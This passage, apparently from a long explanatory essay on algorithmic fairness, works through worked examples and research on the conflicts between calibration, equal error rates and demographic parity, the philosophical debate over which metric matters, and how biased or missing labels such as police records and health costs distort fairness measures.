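For the repaired tool, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between flagging 50 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of the other. When base rates are unequal, the gap disappears only if the tool flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which makes its flags uninformative. A better tool has a larger gap, up to 30 percentage points for a perfect one. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses the same relationship and how unequal base rates make the two definitions conflict.

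Equal precision alone is easier to combine with demographic parity. If the operator kept a random 200 of group A's 500 flags, each group would have 200 flags and a precision of 80 per cent. But the operator would catch only 32 per cent of the people with the outcome in group A, compared with 80 per cent in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which extends these results to any finite checklist of criteria, credits earlier researchers with showing that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict.

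### The same conflicts in educational testing

Test theorists had worked out much of this by the early 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the work to the years after the Civil Rights Act, when critics asked whether college entrance and employment tests discriminated against Black applicants. Anne Cleary, a researcher at Educational Testing Service, called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low for a group, which is close to asking for calibration. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that institutions select from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. The original two-group tool meets Thorndike's standard because it flags exactly as many people in each group as have the outcome. Thorndike recognised that fairness based on individual predictions and fairness based on group results "will always be in conflict".

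In the same year, Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form using correlations, which measure how closely two things go together. Suppose that success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership, the value in Darlington's graph, and 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's definition then requires the correlation between test scores and group membership to be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and Thorndike's requires it to be 0.2. A definition close to equal error rates requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and one close to demographic parity requires zero.

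Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or if success is unrelated to group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. However, Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the match with modern definitions depends on the scores and outcomes following a particular bell-shaped distribution.

Cole's *Bias in Selection* compared six rival models of fair selection. One was new and required equal true positive rates, an idea that Hardt and colleagues reinvented in 2016 as equal opportunity. Cole also noticed that Cleary's approach can disadvantage members of a group by giving them a higher cut-off when the test predicts poorly for that group. By 1973 the disagreement was well enough known for Flaugher's *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* to explain four of the competing models in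 nontechnical language.

Some of these researchers overstated the conflict. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring equal error rates but rejected the idea, partly because they thought error rates could be equal only if base rates were too. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake. The repaired two-group tool, for example, has equal error rates although the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent.

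Long after the research had faded, Cole wrote that it had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test was fair. In one practical experiment that outlasted the research, the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants against members of their own ethnic group in 1981 and continued until Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### Improving several measures at once

The theorems only rule out equality on certain combinations of measures. Most real tools have room to improve before they reach that limit, so improving one fairness metric does not always worsen another, though people sometimes read the theorems that way.

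Suppose better data lets the two-group tool halve its false positives in both groups, to 50 and 20, without missing any more cases. The false positive rates fall to 10 and 2.5 per cent, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to 7.5. Precision rises to 89 per cent in both groups, the true positive rates stay equal, and the gap in the share flagged narrows from 30 points to 27. But the ratio between the false positive rates is still 4 to 1, and will remain so as long as precision and true positive rates are equal across the groups.

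*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) sorts the common measures into three families: error rates, precision and its counterpart for people the tool clears, and the ratio of flags to actual outcomes. If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that equalises every measure in one family must have gaps in the other two. But an operator can still equalise single measures from different families at once. The two-group tool, for example, has equal precision, equal true positive rates and an equal ratio of flags to outcomes.

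This matters when a company defends a disparity as mathematically inevitable. By Miconi's count, COMPAS flagged 14 per cent more Black defendants than went on to reoffend, but 12 per cent fewer white defendants than went on to do so. Equal precision alone did not require that difference. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility of the metrics as a cover for obvious injustices.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

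An organisation that wants to keep calibration could give up one of the other two requirements. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out what the organisation loses by doing this, assuming it already has the best calibrated score it can get for each group. Their method withholds information about randomly chosen members of the group with the better predictions, replacing each person's score with the group's base rate.

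In the scored version of the two-group example, giving a random sixth of group A a score of 0.5 lowers the average score of its members with the outcome from 0.68 to 0.65, the same as in group B, and the scores remain calibrated. But people in group A without the outcome now average 0.35 instead of 0.32, while those in group B still average about 0.09, so the gap between them widens. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other method could make fewer errors while keeping the scores calibrated and equalizing the averages for people with the outcome.

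Sometimes the scores cannot be equalised even this way. To equalise them for people without the outcome, the operator would have to raise group B's average from 0.09 to 0.32. But even if it ignored everything it knew about individuals in group B and gave them all the base rate, the average would rise only to 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same score.

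Their other two tests went better. In data on incomes, they could give women and men who earned over $50,000 equal average scores, but this widened the gap among those who earned less. In data on heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older adults and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted error rose only slightly, because the two groups' totals were already similar.

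Pleiss and colleagues had reservations about their own solution. It helps nobody in the worse-served group, and a patient or defendant may find it hard to accept that an accurate prediction about them was discarded at random. They suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. They also recommend collecting more data or finding better inputs for the group with the worse predictions, which would relax the assumption that the existing scores are the best available.

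### Allowing small gaps

Few organisations need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which each requirement may fail by a small relative error ε. It uses the function:

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

If all three requirements hold to within ε, then either the groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. For an error of 1 per cent, f(ε) is about 0.105, so either the base rates differ by at most about 10 percentage points, or people with the outcome average at least 0.89 in each group. Few tools that predict human behaviour achieve such a high average.

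For an error of 5 per cent, f(ε) is about 0.32, so this general bound does not exclude the two-group example, where the base rates are 30 points apart. The equation in the original proof is stricter. If the scores are exactly calibrated and the averages may differ by 5 per cent between groups, average scores must be below 0.02 for people without the outcome and above 0.93 for people with it, so a small tolerance does not help much when the base rates are that far apart.

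Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They looked at flags instead of scores, and allowed the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision to differ between groups by a few percentage points. They counted the combinations of values, in steps of one point, that satisfied the equation for both groups. Combinations existed only at equal base rates when no difference was allowed, but a tolerance of five points produced them at many unequal base rates too. They became scarcer as the base rates moved apart, with 4,696 when both were 50 per cent and 169 when they were 50 and 20 per cent.

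They also searched five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census records. In each, they looked for a list of people that would keep all three measures within a small tolerance across groups, with 30 per cent of the people on it wrongly included. Such a list existed in 29 of the 32 combinations of prediction task and characteristic. Some suitable lists existed even where base rates differed widely. In predicting travel times to work, racial groups' base rates differed by up to 21 points, and suitable lists could include from 5 to 55 per cent of people. Low base rates made suitable lists harder to find. For the Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 4 per cent for girls and 11 per cent for boys, none existed.

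The search program knew everyone's actual outcome when it chose whom to put on a list. A real tool has to choose without that information, so these results show that approximate fairness is mathematically possible but not that anyone can build a model that achieves it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

The size of the tolerance also needs care. They found that organisations able to act on only a few cases can stay within a tolerance more easily, and the two-group example suggests why. Suppose the operator acts on three in ten of the tool's flags, chosen at random. Counting only those cases, the true positive rate is 24 per cent in both groups, precision is still 80 per cent in both, and the false positive rates are 6 per cent in group A and 1.5 per cent in group B. Every gap is now below five points, but only because the operator acts on fewer people. Among people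 without the outcome, those in group A are still four times as likely to be acted on, so there is no improvement when the disparity is measured as a ratio, as it is under the four-fifths rule.

### When base rates respond to the tool

All of these proofs assume that the tool does not affect base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule based on how the tool is likely to classify them and the consequences of that classification. A group's base rate therefore depends partly on the penalty for being flagged, which the institution can change.

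One proposal avoids the conflict by changing how often each group breaks the rule. The institution first randomises some decisions until the error rates match, much as in the repair of the two-group tool. It then adjusts each group's penalty until both groups break the rule equally often. Because the base rates and error rates are now equal, the groups have identical error tables, so precision matches as well.

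Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is failing to report income. After the repair, people in either group have an 80 per cent chance of being flagged if they break the rule and a 20 per cent chance if they obey it. A heavier penalty for group A might reduce its base rate from 50 to 20 per cent, and precision would then be 50 per cent in both groups. However, flagged members of group A would face a heavier penalty than flagged members of group B. Penn and Patty acknowledge this, but note that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision, and that in some circumstances equal penalties are compatible with the other requirements.

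A fine that depends on income is much easier to defend than one that depends on race. The approach also works only for outcomes that people can control. Heavier penalties will not make anyone less likely to have a disease, and they may do little to reduce overpayments that happen because households misunderstood complicated benefit rules.

### Limits that do not depend on conflicting metrics

Choosing a single metric avoids the conflicts between definitions, but it can still reduce accuracy. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) considers any task in which even the best possible rule makes some errors for a particular group. It proves that if everyone else's error rate is no higher than that group's, the overall error rate is at least the lowest error rate achievable for the group, multiplied by the ratio of everyone else's error rate to the group's.

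Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the population, and the lowest achievable error rate is 10 per cent for its members and 1 per cent for everyone else. The most accurate rule then has an overall error rate of 2.8 per cent. If the two error rates must be equal, the overall rate is at least 10 per cent, because the group's rate can't fall below 10 per cent and everyone else's must rise to match it. If everyone else's error rate can be half the group's, the minimum overall rate falls to 6 per cent.

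Than's second theorem concerns tasks for which a perfect rule exists but the developer has only a limited sample to learn from. For any learning method, the expected ratio between the error rates is at least one quarter on some task of this kind. Than sets a minimum value for the denominator so that tiny error rates do not inflate the ratio, and takes the theorem as proof that clean data cannot guarantee fairness. The conclusion is plausible, since small groups supply fewer examples, but the bound is weak evidence for it because equal error rates give a ratio of one, which also satisfies the bound. The theorem also describes the worst possible task, which may not resemble the one a developer faces.

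A third result concerns models that are too simple to represent a pattern specific to one group. More data will not fix that, but a more flexible model might. The unavoidable errors in Than's first theorem are not necessarily permanent either, since they depend on the information the tool has about each person. A lender that cannot tell which applicants with short credit histories will repay might predict this better using their rent payments, and could then reduce its errors for that group without adding any for the others.

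## Which definition should decide when they conflict?

Better information can narrow the gaps between groups, but when base rates differ, an organisation usually still has to decide which gap matters most. The impossibility theorems imply a choice between kinds of unfairness only if each of the conflicting metrics measures fairness, and several philosophers and computer scientists deny that they all do.

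### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that calibration within groups is the only common metric that a fair tool might have to satisfy. He describes a prediction that nobody could call unfair and checks which metrics it fails.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labelled with its chance of landing heads. An organiser then sends each person at random to one of two rooms and tries to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and this one doesn't use any information about the rooms.

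Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The results are:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
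| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The method fails ten of the eleven metrics Hedden considers. It passes only calibration, since three-quarters of the coins labelled 0.75 land heads, and likewise for the other labels. He concludes that none of the ten it fails is necessary for fairness. The impossibility theorems cannot explain the failures, because the base rates are equal. The method does worse in room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict.

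Calibration is the only metric that Hedden's example does not rule out as a requirement of fairness, but the example does not prove that it is one. Hedden finds the requirement plausible because a score ought to be equally strong evidence about anyone. He does not claim that calibration guarantees fairness, and he allows that failing the other metrics can be a sign that something is wrong. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even the claim that calibration is necessary, arguing that we do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. One could equally conclude that ordinary hiring deserves more criticism than it gets.

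### Are people like coins?

We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. We can't release a defendant a thousand times to see how often they reoffend, so the developers of COMPAS had to estimate risk from what other defendants did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that this difference matters morally. For example, an insurer could base a driver's premium on that driver's own record or on the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. In the second case, a careful driver may pay more because of other people's accidents.

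On their view, predicting someone's behaviour from other people's data is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, as when a doctor uses group statistics to save a patient's life. They suggest that such predictions might sometimes be justified only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, in which case equal error rates could be necessary after all.

Viganò and colleagues show that Hedden's coin example leaves the question open for most machine learning, but not that any particular metric is necessary. Hedden's paper contains a partial answer to them. He imagines an ordinary, well-calibrated tool for predicting something like reoffending, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The error rates could differ between the rooms by chance, but nobody would have been treated unfairly because of their room. Such a tool could have learned entirely from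 other people's data, so relying on that data does not seem enough to make equal error rates a requirement.

More importantly, as Hedden acknowledges, the rooms have no effect on the coins, while race and sex affect people's lives and therefore the inputs to the tool. Also, no one could make room B's coins easier to predict. But if a lender makes more mistakes about a minority because it never collected useful data on them, the extra mistakes are partly the lender's fault.

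### Belief and action

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal precision is the wrong kind of test, because precision concerns what to believe and fairness usually concerns what we do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies, but still recommend treatment because the disease is fatal. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case and acquit him in a criminal one. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

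Hellman therefore compares how a tool balances the two kinds of error across groups, dividing each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that followed this principle only for white defendants would be discriminating. COMPAS can seem to do something similar. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio is 45 to 28, or about 1.6, for Black defendants and 23 to 48, or about 0.5, for white defendants.

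Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the organiser used the same cut-off in both. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. The data might be wrong, or the tool might be "compounding injustice". For example, if Black pupils left school early because their schools were worse, a tool that counts early leaving as a risk factor uses past mistreatment as a reason to treat them worse now.

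This is a convincing case for investigating, but the division between belief and action is less convincing, because people act on what scores lead them to believe. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 per cent for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be detaining Black defendants on weaker evidence. Long (2020) uses this example in *Fairness in machine learning* to argue that calibration does matter to fair treatment and that equal false positive rates do not.

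### The case against equal false positive rates

Long imagines a lecturer marking papers from two classes of 30 students, where the only grades are A and B. In class 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In class 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, 80 per cent of the Bs the lecturer gives are correct. Class 1 gets 10 Bs, of which 2 are mistaken, and class 2 gets 20, of which 4 are mistaken. The false positive rate, meaning the share of A-standard papers that got a B, is therefore 2 out of 20 in class 1 and 4 out of 10 in class 2.

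Filbert, a class 2 student who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in class 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in class 1, because the lecturer would have marked his paper the same way. A gap isn't unfair to a group if it gives nobody in that group a reason to prefer being in the other group. Filbert can still complain that his grade is wrong.

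The argument works if the lecturer would have given the same paper the same grade in either class. Long stipulates this, but it does not follow from the figures. A single standard could produce them only if the A-standard papers in class 2 looked weaker on average than those in class 1. If they looked just as good, the lecturer must have marked class 2 more harshly, perhaps after noticing that it was the weaker class. Filbert would then have a legitimate complaint, even though the Bs are equally reliable in both classes. So before dismissing a gap in false positive rates, an auditor needs to check that the tool gives people the same result on the same evidence.

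Long also offers an explanation of why equal false positive rates seem so obviously fair. Suppose we knew which people were suitable for a trip but did not have room for all of them. It would be fair to hold a lottery that gave each suitable person the same chance of being left behind, whatever their sex. Equal false positive rates resemble this lottery. But someone using a prediction does not yet know who is suitable, and can only treat people alike based on the available evidence.

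### One threshold for everyone

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel recommend a rule that fits Long's argument. An organisation should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, then apply the same threshold to everyone. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It makes sense to flag someone when the expected cost of missing them is at least as high as the expected cost of flagging them wrongly. If correct decisions cost nothing, this gives:

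threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Hellman's concern about the balance between errors therefore matters in this approach, but it determines the threshold, not the error rates.

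Error rates usually differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold. Imagine two towns, North and South, with 1,000 people each. Everyone has either a 60 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of some outcome, the risk estimates are accurate, and the threshold is 50 per cent.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People at 20% risk, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
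| Flagged people without the outcome | 200 | 80 |
| All people without the outcome | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

Two people with the same risk get the same result in either town, but the false positive rate is three times as high in North. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this infra-marginality. A marginal person is one whose risk is right at the threshold, and fairness on their view means using the same threshold for each group. Error rates are averages over everybody, including people far from the threshold, so they vary with the mix of people in each group.

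Equalising the false positive rates, for instance by flagging 200 of South's low-risk people, would give people with the same risk different results because of where they live.

A single threshold, like calibration, can require an organisation to take a protected characteristic into account. Because COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County, women with a score of 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a 5. A judge who set the threshold for detention at 7 for everyone would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for each sex, which its supreme court has approved on the grounds that they are more accurate. The example also complicates the case for calibration, because every defendant has both a race and a sex, and a tool can be calibrated by race but not by sex.

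Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is sometimes wrong. If detention harms Black defendants and their communities more than it harms others, a higher threshold for them may be justified. A university might set different standards because a diverse student body benefits everyone on campus. These exceptions depend on the consequences of the decisions, not on a gap in error rates.

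### Discrimination with calibrated scores

Calibration is much easier to achieve than accuracy, and a dishonest organisation can exploit this. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain, often minority, neighbourhoods. A bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories.

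Suppose half the applicants in a mostly minority neighbourhood have a 5 per cent risk of default and the other half have a 35 per cent risk. The bank gives all of them a score of 20 per cent. If minority and majority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are perfectly calibrated by race. If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 15 per cent, it turns down everybody in the neighbourhood, including the half who are very likely to repay.

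The bank has also applied one threshold to everyone, so a single threshold doesn't protect applicants unless the scores use the available relevant information. A developer can cause the same problem unintentionally by leaving out a useful input. To detect either case, an auditor has to ask what the organisation could have known about each applicant, which a table of scores and outcomes doesn't show.

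### Attempts to remove the conflict

Some philosophers have looked for new metrics that keep the strengths of the old ones. In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. In the two-group example, where the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, the average scores should be 0.3 apart. A larger difference would exaggerate how much riskier group A is, and a smaller one would understate it.

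This is less demanding than calibration, since a tool that added 0.1 to everybody's score would still pass. Hedden's coins pass too, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms, so his example is no objection to it. But base rate tracking still conflicts with equal error rates for scores. If people with the outcome have an average score of y in both groups, and people without it have an average of x, then:

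gap in average scores = gap in base rates × (y − x)

When base rates differ, the two gaps are equal only if y − x = 1, which requires perfect prediction. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a different condition, Spanning. Calibration implies Spanning, but Spanning, unlike calibration, is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. A further argument is needed to show that fairness requires either Spanning or equal error rates.

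Fabian Beigang suggests matching people in one group with comparable people in the other, then calculating the usual error rates and precision only for the matched people. In the example of the two towns, we could match South's 200 high-risk people with 200 from North, and North's 500 low-risk people with 500 from South. Both matched groups then have 700 people, a false positive rate of 17 per cent, a true positive rate of 55 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. The conflict disappears because the matched groups have the same base rate.

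Deciding who counts as comparable is harder outside an invented example. If an analyst matches defendants on their arrest records, and police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the comparison removes part of what the critics objected to. If the analyst matches on very few characteristics, the original conflict comes back. Matching is a good way to find out whether a tool treats similar people differently, but people who disagree about which similarities are relevant will get different answers.

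### Choosing by who bears the mistakes

The choice of metric could also depend on what the tool is for. Long describes a case in which officials use COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, so a false positive benefits the person who gets it. Equalising false positive rates seemed to protect Black defendants when the scores were used for detention. Here it would mean raising the threshold for Black defendants, so some would lose the payment while white defendants with the same risk kept it.

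If a flag leads to a home inspection, a false positive harms a household that did nothing wrong, which is a good reason to compare false positive rates. If a flag leads to a scholarship, the able students the tool missed have the most to complain about, so true positive rates are more relevant. Neither comparison shows by itself that the tool is unfair, for the reasons given by Long and by Corbett-Davies and Goel, but each focuses on the people a mistake would hurt.

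Mistakes can also affect people whom the tool never scored. Hellman discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to judge criminal justice tools by their harms and benefits for a racial minority as a whole. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so detaining dangerous defendants may protect others in their community. Hellman thinks the right comparison is between the Black and white people whom the tool scores. Huq's approach can help decide whether a policy does more good than harm, but a man wrongly held in jail might reasonably object that his neighbours' safety doesn't make up for it.

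The drawback of choosing by context is how much freedom it gives organisations. A company that picks its metric after seeing the results can often find one it passes. Hertweck (2023), summarising *People are not coins* for a general audience, says it is an open question how to find the right criterion for a given context. At the least, an organisation could say in advance which mistakes it considers most serious and who would suffer from them.

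Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the debate about fair algorithms is worth having in this form. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes", so we should assess a system's harms in its organisational and political setting. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) defends a middle position, that predictive models must meet their own standard of justice, separate from the justice of the decisions people make with them, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it. The redlining example supports this, because the bank's scores are objectionable before anybody refuses a loan. But Narayanan is right that we cannot tell how much harm a score does without knowing how people use it.

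### Where unequal base rates come from

Many of these disagreements depend on why the base rates differ. If we treat the difference simply as a fact about the people being scored, it seems fair to treat people with the same risk the same way and accept unequal error rates as a by-product. If the difference results from injustice, the same policy makes people who have already been wronged bear more of the mistakes. This remains a problem even if the data records every outcome accurately.

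Hedden grants that injustice can cause unequal base rates, but he would usually correct it without changing the predictions. He compares the problem to that of a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. The city could exempt poorer drivers from a congestion charge, but it would do better to charge everyone and cut poorer people's taxes. Similarly, a government could keep its predictions accurate while reforming criminal justice, paying reparations or changing how officials act on the scores.

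Hellman thinks whoever uses the score also has a responsibility. She imagines a parole board that knows prisoners abused as children are more likely to reoffend. The statistic may be accurate, but a board that keeps someone in prison longer because of it adds to the harm the abuser did. Later reforms to child protection would not help that prisoner. But a board that ignores the abuse will release some people it has reason to think are dangerous, and their victims would not deserve that harm either.

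In practice, the two views can lead to the same decision. Hedden accepts that reform elsewhere is often politically impossible, or beyond the powers of the company or local authority that runs the tool. He says that in some of those cases there is good reason to modify a fair tool or stop using it. He and Hellman could therefore agree that the parole board should disregard childhood abuse, while disagreeing about whether the prediction itself was unfair.

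## What if the data record the wrong thing?

Hellman's parole board relied on an accurate statistic, but the labels in real data are often inaccurate. ProPublica and its critics judged COMPAS by new arrests, but police do not catch everyone who offends, and they may catch a larger share of the offenders in one group than in another. Most fairness metrics compare a tool's predictions with labels like these, so errors in the labels carry over into the metrics.

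### Perfect predictions of faulty records

Two hypothetical districts, East and West, each have 1,000 residents, 300 of whom commit an offence. Police patrol East more heavily, so they record 240 of its offenders but only 120 of West's. They never record an innocent person. A tool trained on these records learns to predict perfectly who is recorded.

| Measure | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 24% | 12% |
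| True positive rate, judged by police records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by police records | 0% | 0% |
| Precision, judged by police records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of actual offenders flagged | 80% | 40% |

The tool has equal error rates and perfect calibration when measured against the records. But it is actually twice as likely to flag an offender who lives in East as one who lives in West. Among the people it clears, 8 per cent in East and 20 per cent in West have committed an offence.

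Demographic parity is the only common metric that the tool fails, because it is the only one that does not use the labels. But this failure would be a false alarm if East really had 240 offenders and West 120, and the police had recorded them all. The first four rows of the table would not change. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out more generally that nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone, because a real difference between groups would look the same.

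Demographic parity can also miss a problem. If East had 200 offenders and West had 400, but police recorded 200 in each, the tool would flag a fifth of each district and pass every test, yet miss half of West's offenders.

Forcing a tool to satisfy demographic parity does not always correct for biased labels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a lender with biased labels. Demographic parity removed all the disparities only because the simulation distorted the labels in a particularly simple way. The other fairness constraints failed no matter how the labels were distorted, because they all relied on those labels.

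A measured gap between groups can narrow while the real gap widens. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested software that outlines objects in pictures, using deliberately corrupted labels. In one set of photographs, heavier corruption narrowed the measured gap between subgroups from 11.4 to 10 percentage points, but the gap measured against the clean labels grew from 5.5 to 17 points. Researchers call this the biased ruler effect.

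### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Outsiders rarely see how such a product works, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to its inputs, label and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors for a decision.

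The algorithm did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label.

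But the programme was meant for people with complex health needs, and the scores were badly miscalibrated for those needs. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

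The explanation was that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

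The researchers estimated its size by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the least ill white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

People often cite that increase as the effect of changing the label, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, do. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm knows in advance. The researchers tested the change of label separately, by training three new models on the same data. These are the results for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

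| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the widely cited one. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The developer had a reason for its choice, since one aim of these programmes is to save money, although the evidence is that they mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

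Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those the new model predicted would be sickest would have given 26.9 per cent.

### What has happened since

The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the old label. The new label reduced that gap by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build the new label into a later version of the product. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm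 at one hospital. The national replication makes this less of a concern, though other products could still behave differently.

Later work has tried to make such problems easier to catch. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) has developers check whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool that compares several possible labels and identifies the least biased one, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. The tool helps only if somebody has already recorded a better label.

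The choice of inputs also matters when a label is biased, because leaving some out can improve predictions of the outcome the developer cares about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined this by returning to the health-care case. In the example of East and West, a person's district helps to predict a police record but not an offence, so a tool that ignored district would be a better guide to offending.

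### Outcomes nobody observed

Sometimes the label is missing altogether. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court cannot see whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

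Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 70 in each group would repay. The bank lends to everyone in the first group. In the second, it lends only to 40 people whom a loan officer has met and trusts, and 36 of them repay. The repayment rates in its records are therefore 70 and 90 per cent. A model trained on these records would rate the second group as safer, although both groups are equally likely to repay. An auditor using the same records would miss the 34 people in the second group who would have repaid but were turned away. Every creditworthy applicant in the first group got a loan, compared with about half of those in the second.

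D'Amour describes new statistical methods for evaluating systems in this situation, which their developers tried out in criminal justice. Because such methods cannot recover the outcome of a loan that the bank never made, they have to rely on assumptions or on evidence from similar people who were treated differently.

### Who appears in police records

Police records have a similar gap, because officers do not usually write reports about people they see but do not stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this can hide discrimination from researchers who study what happens after a stop.

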